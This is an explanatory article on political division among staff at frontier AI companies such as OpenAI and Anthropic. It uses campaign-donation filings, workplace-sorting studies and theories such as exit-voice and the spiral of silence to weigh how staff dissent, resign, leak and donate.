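# Political division among staff at AI companies, and its effects on dissent, leaks and company culture

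## What political division inside an AI company means

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people who disagree about party politics, military contracts, regulation and how fast to develop the technology. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He thought that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Several colleagues who stayed at the company endorsed his concerns (Curi, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026).

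The phrase "political division" covers several different situations. Coxon's complaint was about AI, not political parties. The colleagues who backed him were criticising their employer rather than each other. One man left over concerns shared by others who stayed.

### Party politics and AI policy

Staff at an AI company can divide along two axes. The partisan axis is the divide between Democrats and Republicans, or between left and right. The AI policy axis covers disagreement over how fast companies should develop AI and how strictly governments should regulate it. You can infer less than you might expect about someone's position on one axis from their position on the other.

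Take Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He is a longtime Democratic operative whose career goes back to the Clinton White House, as Lapowsky recounts in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He was also among those who advised on the creation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). Another longtime Democratic operative, Josh Vlasto, co-leads it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The group spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. So there were Democrats on both sides of a fight about regulating AI. (A campaign professional's work is weak evidence of his private opinions, and Lehane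 has since told reporters that he disliked some of the group's activities. But the work itself clearly did not follow party lines.)

The evidence from the researchers themselves is looser. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who holds long off-the-record conversations with people at the frontier labs, said in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi that some were libertarians, some were leftists and some did not care about politics. When asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. This is an informal sample, partly of Sun's friends and acquaintances, and people who share that forecast may still disagree about how to respond. Someone who expects mass unemployment may want to slow everything down or to get rich before it arrives, and Sun met people with the latter motive too. The coalition against AI that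 Sun describes outside the companies is just as mixed, and includes labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights.

The divide over AI policy is not tidy either, because leaders as well as staff can favor caution. Someone can want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers in that position, asking governments and rivals for a restraint they do not think they can safely exercise by themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that same week that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

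### Divided from whom?

Suppose a company asks its 100 employees to place themselves on a scale from 0 (stop building) to 10 (build as fast as possible). If 50 answer 1 and 50 answer 9, the staff is polarised, meaning its opinions have gathered into two opposed camps. Polarisation is called affective when the camps also dislike or distrust each other, which this survey doesn't measure. If the answers spread evenly from 0 to 10, people disagree a good deal but don't form camps. If 95 people answer 2, the staff mostly agrees, which is close to the opposite of polarisation. Such agreement can result from political sorting, the tendency of people with similar politics to end up in the same workplace because they chose it, were hired there or stayed.

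Now suppose that the executives of the like-minded company answer 8. The company then has a staff–executive split, a division between employees and their leaders, even though almost all the staff agree with one another. From outside, this can look much like polarisation, because both produce arguments, resignations and newspaper stories.

OpenAI's political donations in 2026 look more like a split between staff and executives. Pho and Waldron reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (2026) that the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose, while the employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic they found workers and executives "walking in lockstep". Because donors select themselves, this is evidence about the most politically engaged employees and only weakly about the thousands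 who gave nothing. It also covers only one question. Less than three weeks after the article appeared, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and some of his colleagues sided with him against the company's safety practices.

Divisions among staff also change over time. OpenAI employees were arguing with one another about safety before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, according to Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*. Yet within days of the dismissal, hundreds of employees and managers were threatening to quit unless Altman came back, which he did. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, looked back on the company of that moment as "a model of unity". These accounts can both be true, because people who disagreed about safety could still agree about who should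 run the company. The earlier arguments did not necessarily cause the dismissal, since the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for how people respond to discontent in an organization come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that when a firm, an association or a state gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). When people leave, management can see that they are going but not why. Through voice, members explain their reasons, but this takes effort and may achieve nothing. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay long enough to try voice.

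Hirschman's less obvious claim is that easy exit can weaken voice. His example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality notice first, and those who can afford a private school move their children there. The school thereby loses the very parents who would have complained most effectively, and the officials in charge may even welcome the quiet. The same thing could happen at an AI company. If the researchers most alarmed about safety are the likeliest to resign, each resignation leaves behind a slightly less alarmed workforce. Anthropic's own origin looks like a case of this, since its founders were former OpenAI researchers who, as ABC15 notes, cited concerns about governance when they left. Whatever pressure they might have gone on exerting inside OpenAI, they exerted from outside, as competitors. (It did not leave OpenAI silent, as the events of 2026 make plain.)

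Brian Barry objected to the scheme in 1974 on the grounds that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither. Doing neither is common at work, where managers may see a complaint as disloyalty. Some of that silence is self-censorship, which is withholding an opinion because of what others may think or do.

A more serious challenge comes from William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, who in 2017 turned Hirschman's idea into a formal model of citizens and governments and concluded that voice has power only when a credible threat of exit stands behind it. The logic carries over to a workplace. Let *B* be what a concession is worth to an employee and *E* what it would cost that employee to leave. Let *L* be what the company would lose by the departure and *C* what the concession would cost it. The company gives way only if

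*E* < *B* and *L* > *C*.

An employee's threat to quit isn't credible if they would lose more by leaving than they would gain from the concession. Even when the threat is credible, the company lets the employee leave if it would lose more by conceding.

This conflicts less with Hirschman's school example than it seems to. The school suffers because the parents have left, whereas people in the model get their way because they could leave but haven't yet. The option to leave strengthens voice, and using it gives up that leverage, at least for the person who leaves. Leaving can sometimes strengthen the voice of those who stay. Hirschman later acknowledged that in East Germany in 1989, the wave of emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Coxon's resignation, followed by his colleagues' endorsements, may be a very small example of the same effect.

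### Where the outlets fit

Most dissent by staff at AI companies is voice, and its forms differ mainly in their audience. Internal argument is addressed to management. In May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. On 1 June, the company published a post distancing itself from the group. An open letter makes the same sort of appeal in public, with the added weight of many signatures. More than 1,000 people backed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which Curi counts among the letters signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

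Political donations are a less typical form of voice because they bypass management. An employee who gives to a candidate may help change the laws the employer works under, but is not trying to persuade the employer of anything.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information to outsiders, whatever the motive. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, drew on a set of internal Slack messages. Leaking is often a form of voice, but people also leak out of vanity or to damage a rival, so a leak does not by itself show that a company is divided. Whistleblowing has a narrower purpose, which is to disclose suspected wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A single disclosure can be both a leak and an act of whistleblowing.

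Resignation is exit, and a public resignation is also voice, a combination Barry said was possible. The amount of voice varies. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he released a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI's staff used the kind of voice described in the formal model when they jointly threatened to resign in 2023.

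### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab, and the non-profit kept control when the business became a public benefit corporation in 2025. Outside investors own large stakes. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (2026), last updated in July, puts the headcount at roughly 4,500. In March, Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) had relayed a plan for rapid growth. Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* gives the starting point as the same 4,500, so either the hiring was slow to begin or the July figure was already out of date.

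Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public (2026). It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, registers shares for a proposed public sale. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Employees thus have a small formal role in controlling the company as well as an informal one. The only recent headcount, roughly 5,000 for June 2026, is shaky because it comes from an anonymous web page, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*.

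Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent, Alphabet, started in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI lab in 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, develops its models in a division under Alexandr Wang. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through his voting shares. Alphabet and Meta report headcount for the whole company, not for the people who build frontier models. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, another of his companies, acquired it in February 2026. There is no reliable recent count of xAI's staff.

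The counts are rough, but they help put visible dissent in proportion. Even if nobody at Google had signed, a thousand signatures would be about a tenth of the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a lot of people to criticise their own industry in public, but still a minority. Some who did not sign no doubt agreed.

### Why a few researchers can bargain

Most employees who dislike their company's politics have little bargaining power, but a small number of AI researchers have more. Few people know how to improve a frontier model, so losing one of them hurts the company (*L* is large), and several rivals would hire that person immediately (*E* is small).

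Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, Curi reports, and some come with favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post opinions online. OpenAI's UK arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a cost of about £2.3m each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Two prominent researchers left Google in a single month, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic, and several of Meta's expensive recruits also left quickly, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

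Employees plausibly have leverage over company policy, but the claim that they changed OpenAI's rests heavily on the word of the people who say they did so. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep their best researchers, and employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards supporting some of it. The company's spokesperson said instead that its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. The shift also came as executives faced a growing public backlash and some regulation had come to look inevitable.

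*C* also depends on the concession. Endorsing a transparency bill hurts a company much less than losing a star scientist. A company that slows down while its competitors do not could lose the lead, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out most slowing down unless the whole industry does it. If the model is right, scarce researchers should win concessions on lobbying and disclosure far more easily than on speed.

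Money can also discourage dissent. Unvested shares make leaving more expensive, and people who joined for the pay may not want to use their leverage to influence policy. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about such new recruits. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information suggests that even employees with leverage can be fired.

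A salesperson or recruiter at the same company may find another job easily, but the company can replace them, so threatening to leave alone has no effect. They can, however, threaten to leave together. Most of the hundreds who did so in November 2023 could have been replaced individually, but they made up most of the company. Staff have to agree on what they want to make such a threat, so a workforce split into camps would struggle to do it.

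## What is known about the politics of AI company staff

Voter rolls and campaign-finance filings, both public records, are a better guide to how staff lean than newspaper accounts of arguments, because a workforce can argue constantly without splitting into camps. Voter rolls cover tens of millions of American workers, including those who never think about politics, but researchers have mostly used them to study the labour market as a whole. Campaign-finance filings list each donor's employer, so anyone can add up what the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic gave, but only a small fraction of those staff appear in the filings.

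### Who works with whom

The broadest evidence is in "Political segregation in the US workplace" by Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They linked state voter-registration records to more than 100 million online employment profiles, using statistical tools and AI to match the names, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith's Reuben Hurst and Co-Authors Map Political Fault Lines* (2026). They identified over 45 million workers, and the final sample for 2024 has 31 million people in 366 metropolitan areas.

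The researchers had data on both party and employer, so they could compare the coworkers of Democrats with those of Republicans. The average Democrat's coworkers are 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans*. By the same measure, the gap would be about 29 points for two firms of ten people, one with eight Democrats and two Republicans and the other with the reverse. American workplaces are therefore sorted by party, but far from completely segregated.

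Most of the gap reflects where people live and what they do for a living. Controlling for geography, industry and occupation reduces it to 2.9 points, about the same as the equivalent figure for gender. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, one of the most Democratic cities in the country, and they hire highly educated people, who have been moving towards the Democrats for years. A company like that would lean heavily Democratic even if no applicant or recruiter considered politics. Evidence that an AI company selects for politics would have to show that it leans further than would be expected from its location and occupations.

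There is also little sign that workplaces became more segregated between 2012 and 2024, even though national politics became more hostile. The estimated gap was 11.1 points in 2012 and 11.0 in 2024. The universities' own summaries describe a modest rise, but these two estimates are statistically indistinguishable.

These averages cover the whole economy and don't show the lean of any particular employer. *VRscores*, a public database built by the same three researchers, gives the partisanship of more than 534,000 employers with at least five matched employees, based on 24.5 million workers between 2012 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had enough American staff by 2024 to qualify, but it is unconfirmed whether either is included. The University of Maryland's description of the database, *Research From Smith Explores Partisan Lean in the Workplace* (2026), does not mention any AI company.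 Even if AI companies are included, their scores would be of limited use. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, according to Fortune, so a score that stops in 2024 would describe a much smaller company than today's. Scores for Google or Meta would combine the people who build frontier models with those who sell advertising.

### Whether jobs change people's politics

Coworkers who share political views may have held them before they joined the company, or they may have persuaded one another. To distinguish between these explanations, Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, matched LinkedIn profiles to voter records for 34.5 million people and identified about 1.1 million who changed jobs once between 2013 and 2021.

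Suppose two people make similar moves from company A to company B, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and we check their party registration in 2016. The person who moves in 2017 hasn't yet set foot in company B. If that person's politics already resemble those of B's staff, the resemblance must come from selection, meaning the kind of person who goes to work there. The person who moved in 2015 has been through the same selection and has also spent time at B. The difference between the two is the effect of the workplace. (This assumes that the timing of the move is as good as random, though not the choice of company.)

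Selection explained about 80% of the relationship between workers' politics and their workplaces', and the effect of the job explained the other 20%. The job affected only people who weren't registered with either party at the start. For them, going from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans raised the chance of registering as a Republican by 5 percentage points, and the equivalent effect for Democrats was the same.

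Chinoy and Koenen then tried to measure how much salary people would give up for this preference. They showed people advertisements for the same kind of work at varying salaries, some using words that Democratic-leaning companies favour, such as "community", "empower" and "impact". The median Democrat would give up 2.9% of salary for this wording, and the median Republican would give up 2.4% to avoid it. These are small sums, but a quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6%, and a quarter of Republicans more than 6.9%. In a second experiment, people would give up 8 to 10% to avoid a company that donates to the other party. In the researchers' model, these preferences alone are strong enough to produce roughly the segregation seen in the real labour market.

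The study covers ordinary workers and political parties, so applying it to AI researchers and AI policy requires extrapolation. Chinoy and Koenen also found sorting within parties, which makes that extrapolation more plausible. More liberal Democrats work at companies with more Democrats, and more conservative Republicans work at companies with more Republicans, so people seem to sort on finer distinctions than party. A researcher who chooses Anthropic over a rival because they worry about AI would be doing something similar, as the people who founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI plainly did. But nobody has measured how common this is among the thousands hired since.

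### Staff and their bosses

Studies of the tech industry suggest that its employees are well to the left of the people who run it. In *The Sociological Review*, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling reported that American tech workers held an unusual combination of left-liberal and anti-establishment views. The Institute for Future Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism* says that tech workers sympathised with left-wing values more than staff in any other industry, citing their disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020. Tech bosses were significantly more conservative than their employees.

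That pattern would produce the staff–executive split described earlier, with little division among the staff themselves. But the finding is about tech in general and dates from before the frontier companies grew large. Frake, Hurst and Kagan's data cover every industry, and Hurst told the University of Maryland that senior leaders in the data are also more Republican than the people who work for them. Tech may have an ordinary gap between bosses and staff, with both groups further to the left than in other industries.

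A company's public positions seem to follow its leaders' politics more than its staff's when the two differ. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,917 public stances on nine issues, including climate change and abortion, from 836 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. Companies with more Democratic employees, executives or directors took more liberal stances. Because the politics of these groups tend to match, the researchers also compared each company with itself over time. Most of the relationships then weakened, but the one with the board's politics persisted. The sample includes Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the issues was AI. Still, the findings suggest that a company's public positions are not a reliable summary of what its staff believe.

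### What the filings show, company by company

Donation records have long shown that staff at big technology companies favour Democrats. TheBlaze (2018) reported a study by the research firm GovPredict in which over 90% of political donations by Alphabet employees went to Democrats. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, by Pardes and Burke, found that 15% of donations by staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republican candidates or committees in the 2022 midterm cycle, a larger share than in the previous two cycles.

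Transformer's tracker is the most detailed source for the frontier companies. *About This Tracker* explains that it uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, groups the different ways donors write their employer's name, and follows selected committees with known ties to the AI industry. Its company pages also list donations to candidates in races where AI policy matters. The table sorts those donations by party.

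| Company and date | Total from individuals | To Democrats or committees backing them | To Republicans or committees backing them | To committees that back both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 (Transformer) | $5.29m | $1.67m | $105,000 | $3.51m |
| OpenAI, June 2026 (Transformer) | $12.60m | $103,550 | $0 | $12.5m |
| Google, June 2026 (Transformer) | $274,451 | $255,201 | $19,250 | $0 |

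About two-thirds of the money in Anthropic's row cannot be assigned to a party. Most of that went to Public First, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Another $360,074 went to AnthroPAC, the company's own political action committee. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes it as funded by voluntary staff contributions of up to $5,000 a year and intended for candidates of both parties. Of the money that can be assigned to a party, 94% went to Democrats.

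The 6% that went to Republicans, $105,000, came entirely from two Anthropic employees who gave to a committee backing Republicans sympathetic to AI safety. Both also gave to Democrats, so they were apparently choosing politicians by their stance on AI rather than by party. The donations therefore don't show that there is a group of Republican employees at Anthropic.

The total in OpenAI's row can badly mislead, because over 99% of it is Greg Brockman's $12.5m gift to Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores. Of the 13 donors on the page, 11 gave to Bores or to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress. The dollar total and the donor count are both accurate, but they give opposite impressions of the staff's politics.

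The donations in Google's row show slight signs of the gap between staff and bosses. Apart from $750 in smaller gifts, all the Republican money came from six senior executives and went to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Engineers, researchers and product managers gave almost entirely to Democrats. But one of the executives, Kent Walker, gave $3,500 to Ricketts and the same amount to Haley Stevens, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. Executives often give to both parties to keep access to them, so these gifts may reflect their jobs more than their beliefs.

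On AI policy, ordinary donors at each company lean the same way. In a count for Mission Local covering January 2025 to June 2026, Pho and Waldron found that 45 Anthropic employees gave $254,000 directly to Bores and 34 gave about $200,000 to Wiener. At OpenAI, 16 employees gave $86,000 to Bores and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of that was one software engineer's gift to Public First. No comparable breakdown was found for Meta's AI division or xAI.

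Sorting gifts along this axis takes judgement, because different sources' labels can put the same donor on opposite sides. Mission Local groups Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First, with the committees that favour regulation. Citation Needed, which tracks industry money in politics, classes the same committee as supporting candidates who favour the AI industry. Both labels make some sense, since the money comes largely from an AI company that wants rules for AI companies.

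### About seventy people

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* used a wider net than the tracker. It counted 302 donations totalling more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, an average of more than $12,500 for each employee who donated. It sounds like a company full of activists. But divide the total by the average:

$880,000 ÷ $12,500 ≈ 70 donors.

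Outsiders can't calculate precisely what share of Anthropic's staff the donors were, because headcount was growing so fast. Fortune reported about 2,300 employees in late 2025, and a shaky estimate for June 2026 was 5,000. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees in March, the donors were a little over 2% of them.

The mean also overstates what the typical donor gave. The median donor gave $6,500 in total, about half the mean. The three largest donors gave more than $285,000 between them, nearly a third of all the money, and without them the mean falls below $9,000. An individual may give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so the largest donors had to spread their gifts over many campaigns.

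The 70 donors may not all have wanted stricter regulation of AI, since Bores and Wiener together received about a third of the $880,000 and Transformer doesn't break down the rest by party or policy. Even if they all did, the donations alone would be consistent with anything from 2% to 100% of Anthropic's staff wanting it. The real figure is probably not near the bottom of that range, but the reason to think so is almost entirely other evidence, such as what the company tells applicants about its mission.

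The same calculation for OpenAI provides even less evidence about its staff's politics. Transformer found 162 donations from OpenAI staff, totaling over $300,000, by the end of March. The 16 people who gave to Bores and the 17 who gave to Wiener make up less than 1% of a staff of about 4,500, even if no one gave to both.

AnthroPAC's donors are a slightly broader group. The October tracker lists more than 100 Anthropic employees among them, including recruiters, salespeople and a tax manager as well as researchers. They make up only about 2% of the company's 5,000 employees, and a donation to a committee that supports both parties reveals very little about the donor's own politics.

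Donors are far from a random sample of staff, though 70 people chosen at random would be enough for a rough estimate. Political donors are older, whiter and wealthier than the workforce, and they are sorted into like-minded workplaces about 27% more than non-donors, according to University of Michigan's *Check politics at the door?*. Donations therefore tend to make a company look more politically uniform than it is. *VRscores* compared the two methods across employers and found a correlation of only 0.51. For one employer in five, one method showed a Democratic lean and the other a Republican one.

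Donation filings have an additional bias at AI companies. Transformer notes that many of the largest donors appear to work on AI safety, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money, probably encourages some of the giving. Users of the internet forum LessWrong had publicly urged donations to Bores and Wiener. The filings therefore partly reflect the reach of one social network, which is well represented at Anthropic and present at OpenAI. An engineer outside that network who held the same opinions might never think of donating.

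Donation records also contain errors and gaps. Donors type in their own employer, and GovPredict's analysts had to reconcile 233 versions of Alphabet's name in 2018. Transformer found that someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 was still listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of later gifts. The FEC lists donors only once their gifts reach $200. It also leaves out state races. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to state campaigns in Massachusetts alone while legislators there were considering AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

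### The 99.8% claim

Anthropic's critics often cite a statistic that 99.8% of political donations by people tied to the company went to Democrats. The statistic circulates with various totals, including $200 million. Staff donations in Transformer's tracker come to about $5 million, so most of a total that large must have come from other donors.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* counted donations from the chief executive, board members and investors. Two donors supplied about a third of the $174m. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, gave $38m to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had given over $20m to Democrats before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. The list also included Sam Bankman-Fried, because his money was invested in the company in 2021.

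The 99.8% figure comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, which uses it for two different sets of people. The summary of its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, applies the figure to more than $611m given by Anthropic's founders, directors, investors and employees together with outside donors linked to effective altruism. The press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* (Buzzetti), applies it to "Anthropic founder, board, and employee political donations". This narrower wording spread, and *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) repeated it in November.

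If 99.8% of the $611m in the wide version of the figure went to Democrats, about $1.2m did not. That is more than the $880,000 that Transformer traced to Anthropic employees, so those employees could all have given only to Republicans without contradicting the 99.8% figure. Their donations are too small a share of the total for the figure to be a useful measure of staff opinion.

The narrow version of the claim covers the right people, but by November it was very hard to reconcile with the filings. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reported in October that Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. With the $105,000 from the two employees mentioned above, Republicans received at least $355,000. For that to be only 0.2% of the total, founders, directors and employees would have had to give more than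 $177m. Their known gifts are far below that unless investors, whom the narrow version excludes, are counted too. Millions of dollars also went to Public First, which is not a Democratic committee.

No one has yet compiled the filings in a way that confirms an exact percentage. The summary and the press release don't list the donors behind the figure, Transformer's tracker leaves out gifts unrelated to AI, and the share depends heavily on whether Hastings is counted. The party-specific gifts mentioned here are around 98% Democratic with his included and closer to 82% without them. Neither figure is very reliable, but it is clear enough that people at Anthropic who give to one party mostly give to Democrats.

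Even an individual's donations can be hard to interpret, as Brown's show. Between 2016 and 2022, Brown gave $35 to Bernie Sanders and small or moderate sums to two other Democrats, according to Shultz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. The Republican money came in 2026, when Anthropic was trying to repair its relations with the Trump administration and Brown was acting as a go-between. Shultz regards the change as a convenient rebranding, but Brown's views may really have changed, and we can't tell which from the filings. The $250,000 is almost exactly what 45 of Brown's colleagues gave to Bores combined, so the company's apparent lean changes noticeably depending on how one interprets Brown's donations.

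Counting donations from owners and investors can just as easily make other AI companies look Republican. Shultz notes that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has given at least $276m to help Republicans in the midterms, but that does not make xAI's engineers Republicans. Citation Needed puts the AI industry's political spending in the 2026 cycle at more than $207m, close to the sum critics attribute to Anthropic, and Donald Trump received more of it than any other candidate.

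### Sorting without visible camps

Tech company staff lean Democratic, as do political donors at the frontier AI companies, which suggests partisan sorting. This lean would be expected from location and occupation alone. It is not known whether staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are more lopsided than those at other companies hiring similar people in San Francisco, but researchers could use voter records to find out.

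There is no good evidence of polarisation among the staff on either axis. If Anthropic or OpenAI had two large camps that both cared enough to donate, we would expect to see ordinary employees funding opposite sides, and we mostly don't. The clearest opposition in the filings is between an executive, Brockman, and some of OpenAI's employees.

This argument is weaker on AI policy than on party, because the two sides have different reasons to donate. An OpenAI employee who agrees with Brockman gains almost nothing by adding $3,500 to $12.5m, while one who disagrees may feel that someone should fund the other side. People who want faster AI development can also express that through their work. A large group at OpenAI could therefore oppose strict regulation without ever appearing in the filings.

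Many staff cannot legally appear in these records. Only citizens can vote in federal elections, and US law forbids donations by foreigners who are not permanent residents. These rules exclude many researchers on work visas, along with most staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and at other companies' foreign offices. The records therefore miss people whose opinions on military contracts or the speed of development matter as much as their colleagues', even if their opinions on American parties may matter less.

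Donation records are probably least reliable for people in the political minority. The FEC publishes each donor's name, employer and occupation, and any colleague can search for them. A conservative engineer who would rather not discuss politics at work has a good reason not to give $200 to a Republican. AI companies could employ many such people without it showing in the filings.

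## How political majorities and minorities affect what people say at work

Employees judge what their colleagues think partly from what people say in meetings and on Slack. When an engineer keeps quiet about voting Republican, or about doubting that AI should slow down, coworkers become a little more likely to underestimate how many people at the company hold those views. A company can therefore look more united than it is, even to its own employees.

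### Why outnumbered people go quiet

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people watch which opinions seem popular, and that those who feel outnumbered say less because they fear isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, so more of them go quiet. She called this process the spiral of silence. According to AURA Lab, she was trying to explain why expectations about who would win the 1965 West German election swung sharply while the two main parties were level in voting intentions.

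How far the spiral runs depends on the size of the minority. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees favour strict regulation of AI and 40 oppose it. The 60 always speak. Each of the 40 speaks only if opponents make up a large enough share of those speaking, and the share each one needs is spread evenly between 0 and 50%. If everyone speaks at first, opponents make up 40% of the speakers, which is too small a share for eight of them. Once those eight stop, the share falls to 35% and others drop out. The process settles when 20 opponents are still speaking, a quarter of all speakers.

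The second company starts with 70 supporters and 30 opponents. The opponents' share falls from 30% to 20%, then to 15%, and keeps falling until none of them speaks. Under these made-up rules, any minority smaller than a third eventually goes silent. A visitor would hear a lively argument at the first company and unanimity at the second, though their staffs differ by only ten people.

People are only slightly more likely to voice an opinion when they think others share it. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and whether they expressed it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in who speaks. The correlation was highest when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they encountered directly, at 0.34, or about 12% of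 the variation. That figure may be the better guide to an AI company, because AI researchers encounter AI directly and close colleagues are arguably more like neighbours than like strangers. The effect was no weaker online, so moving an argument to Slack probably wouldn't make people in the minority more willing to speak.

### Misjudging the majority

People can also feel outnumbered when they aren't. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something but think that most of the others believe it. Suppose 70 of 100 employees think their company is moving too fast, but each assumes that everyone else is content. All 70 keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation.

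Employees may keep quiet about their political views because they are in the minority, or because they wrongly think they are. If 70 of a company's 100 employees share a view but each believes most colleagues disagree, publishing an anonymous staff survey would correct their mistake and could encourage more open argument. For a silent minority of 30, the survey would only confirm that they are outnumbered.

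*What Our Workplaces Reveal About Political Division and Why It Matters* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes an experiment that Justin Frake, whose work on voter records appeared earlier, was still preparing in January 2026. His team plans to ask workers what they know about their colleagues' politics, then give some of them anonymised data on the actual political mix of their colleagues and leadership. The researchers want to know whether seeing the data makes people withdraw or changes trust and collaboration.

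### How discussion makes agreement more extreme

A political majority at work can affect people's opinions as well as their willingness to voice them. When people who already lean the same way talk among themselves, they tend to end up further in that direction, an effect known as group polarisation.

In a 2007 study, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. People's anonymous opinions shifted too, so they weren't just trying to please the group.

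There are two usual explanations for why a group that leans one way moves further in that direction after discussion. The first is that most of the arguments people hear favour that side. The second is that people like to be at least as committed as those around them, and they adjust once they learn where the others stand. When people in the minority stay quiet, the group hears fewer opposing arguments, which strengthens the first effect.

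Group polarisation makes a like-minded group more uniform rather than splitting it into camps, as the name might suggest. But it can widen the distance between groups. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale of how fast to build AI, suppose a company's staff average 3 and its executives 7. If each group talks mostly among itself and moves one point further from the other, the gap grows from four points to six, while the staff disagree less with one another. The Colorado groups, though, were strangers who talked briefly. AI researchers have been hearing objections to their views for years, so another conversation with like-minded colleagues may not move them much.

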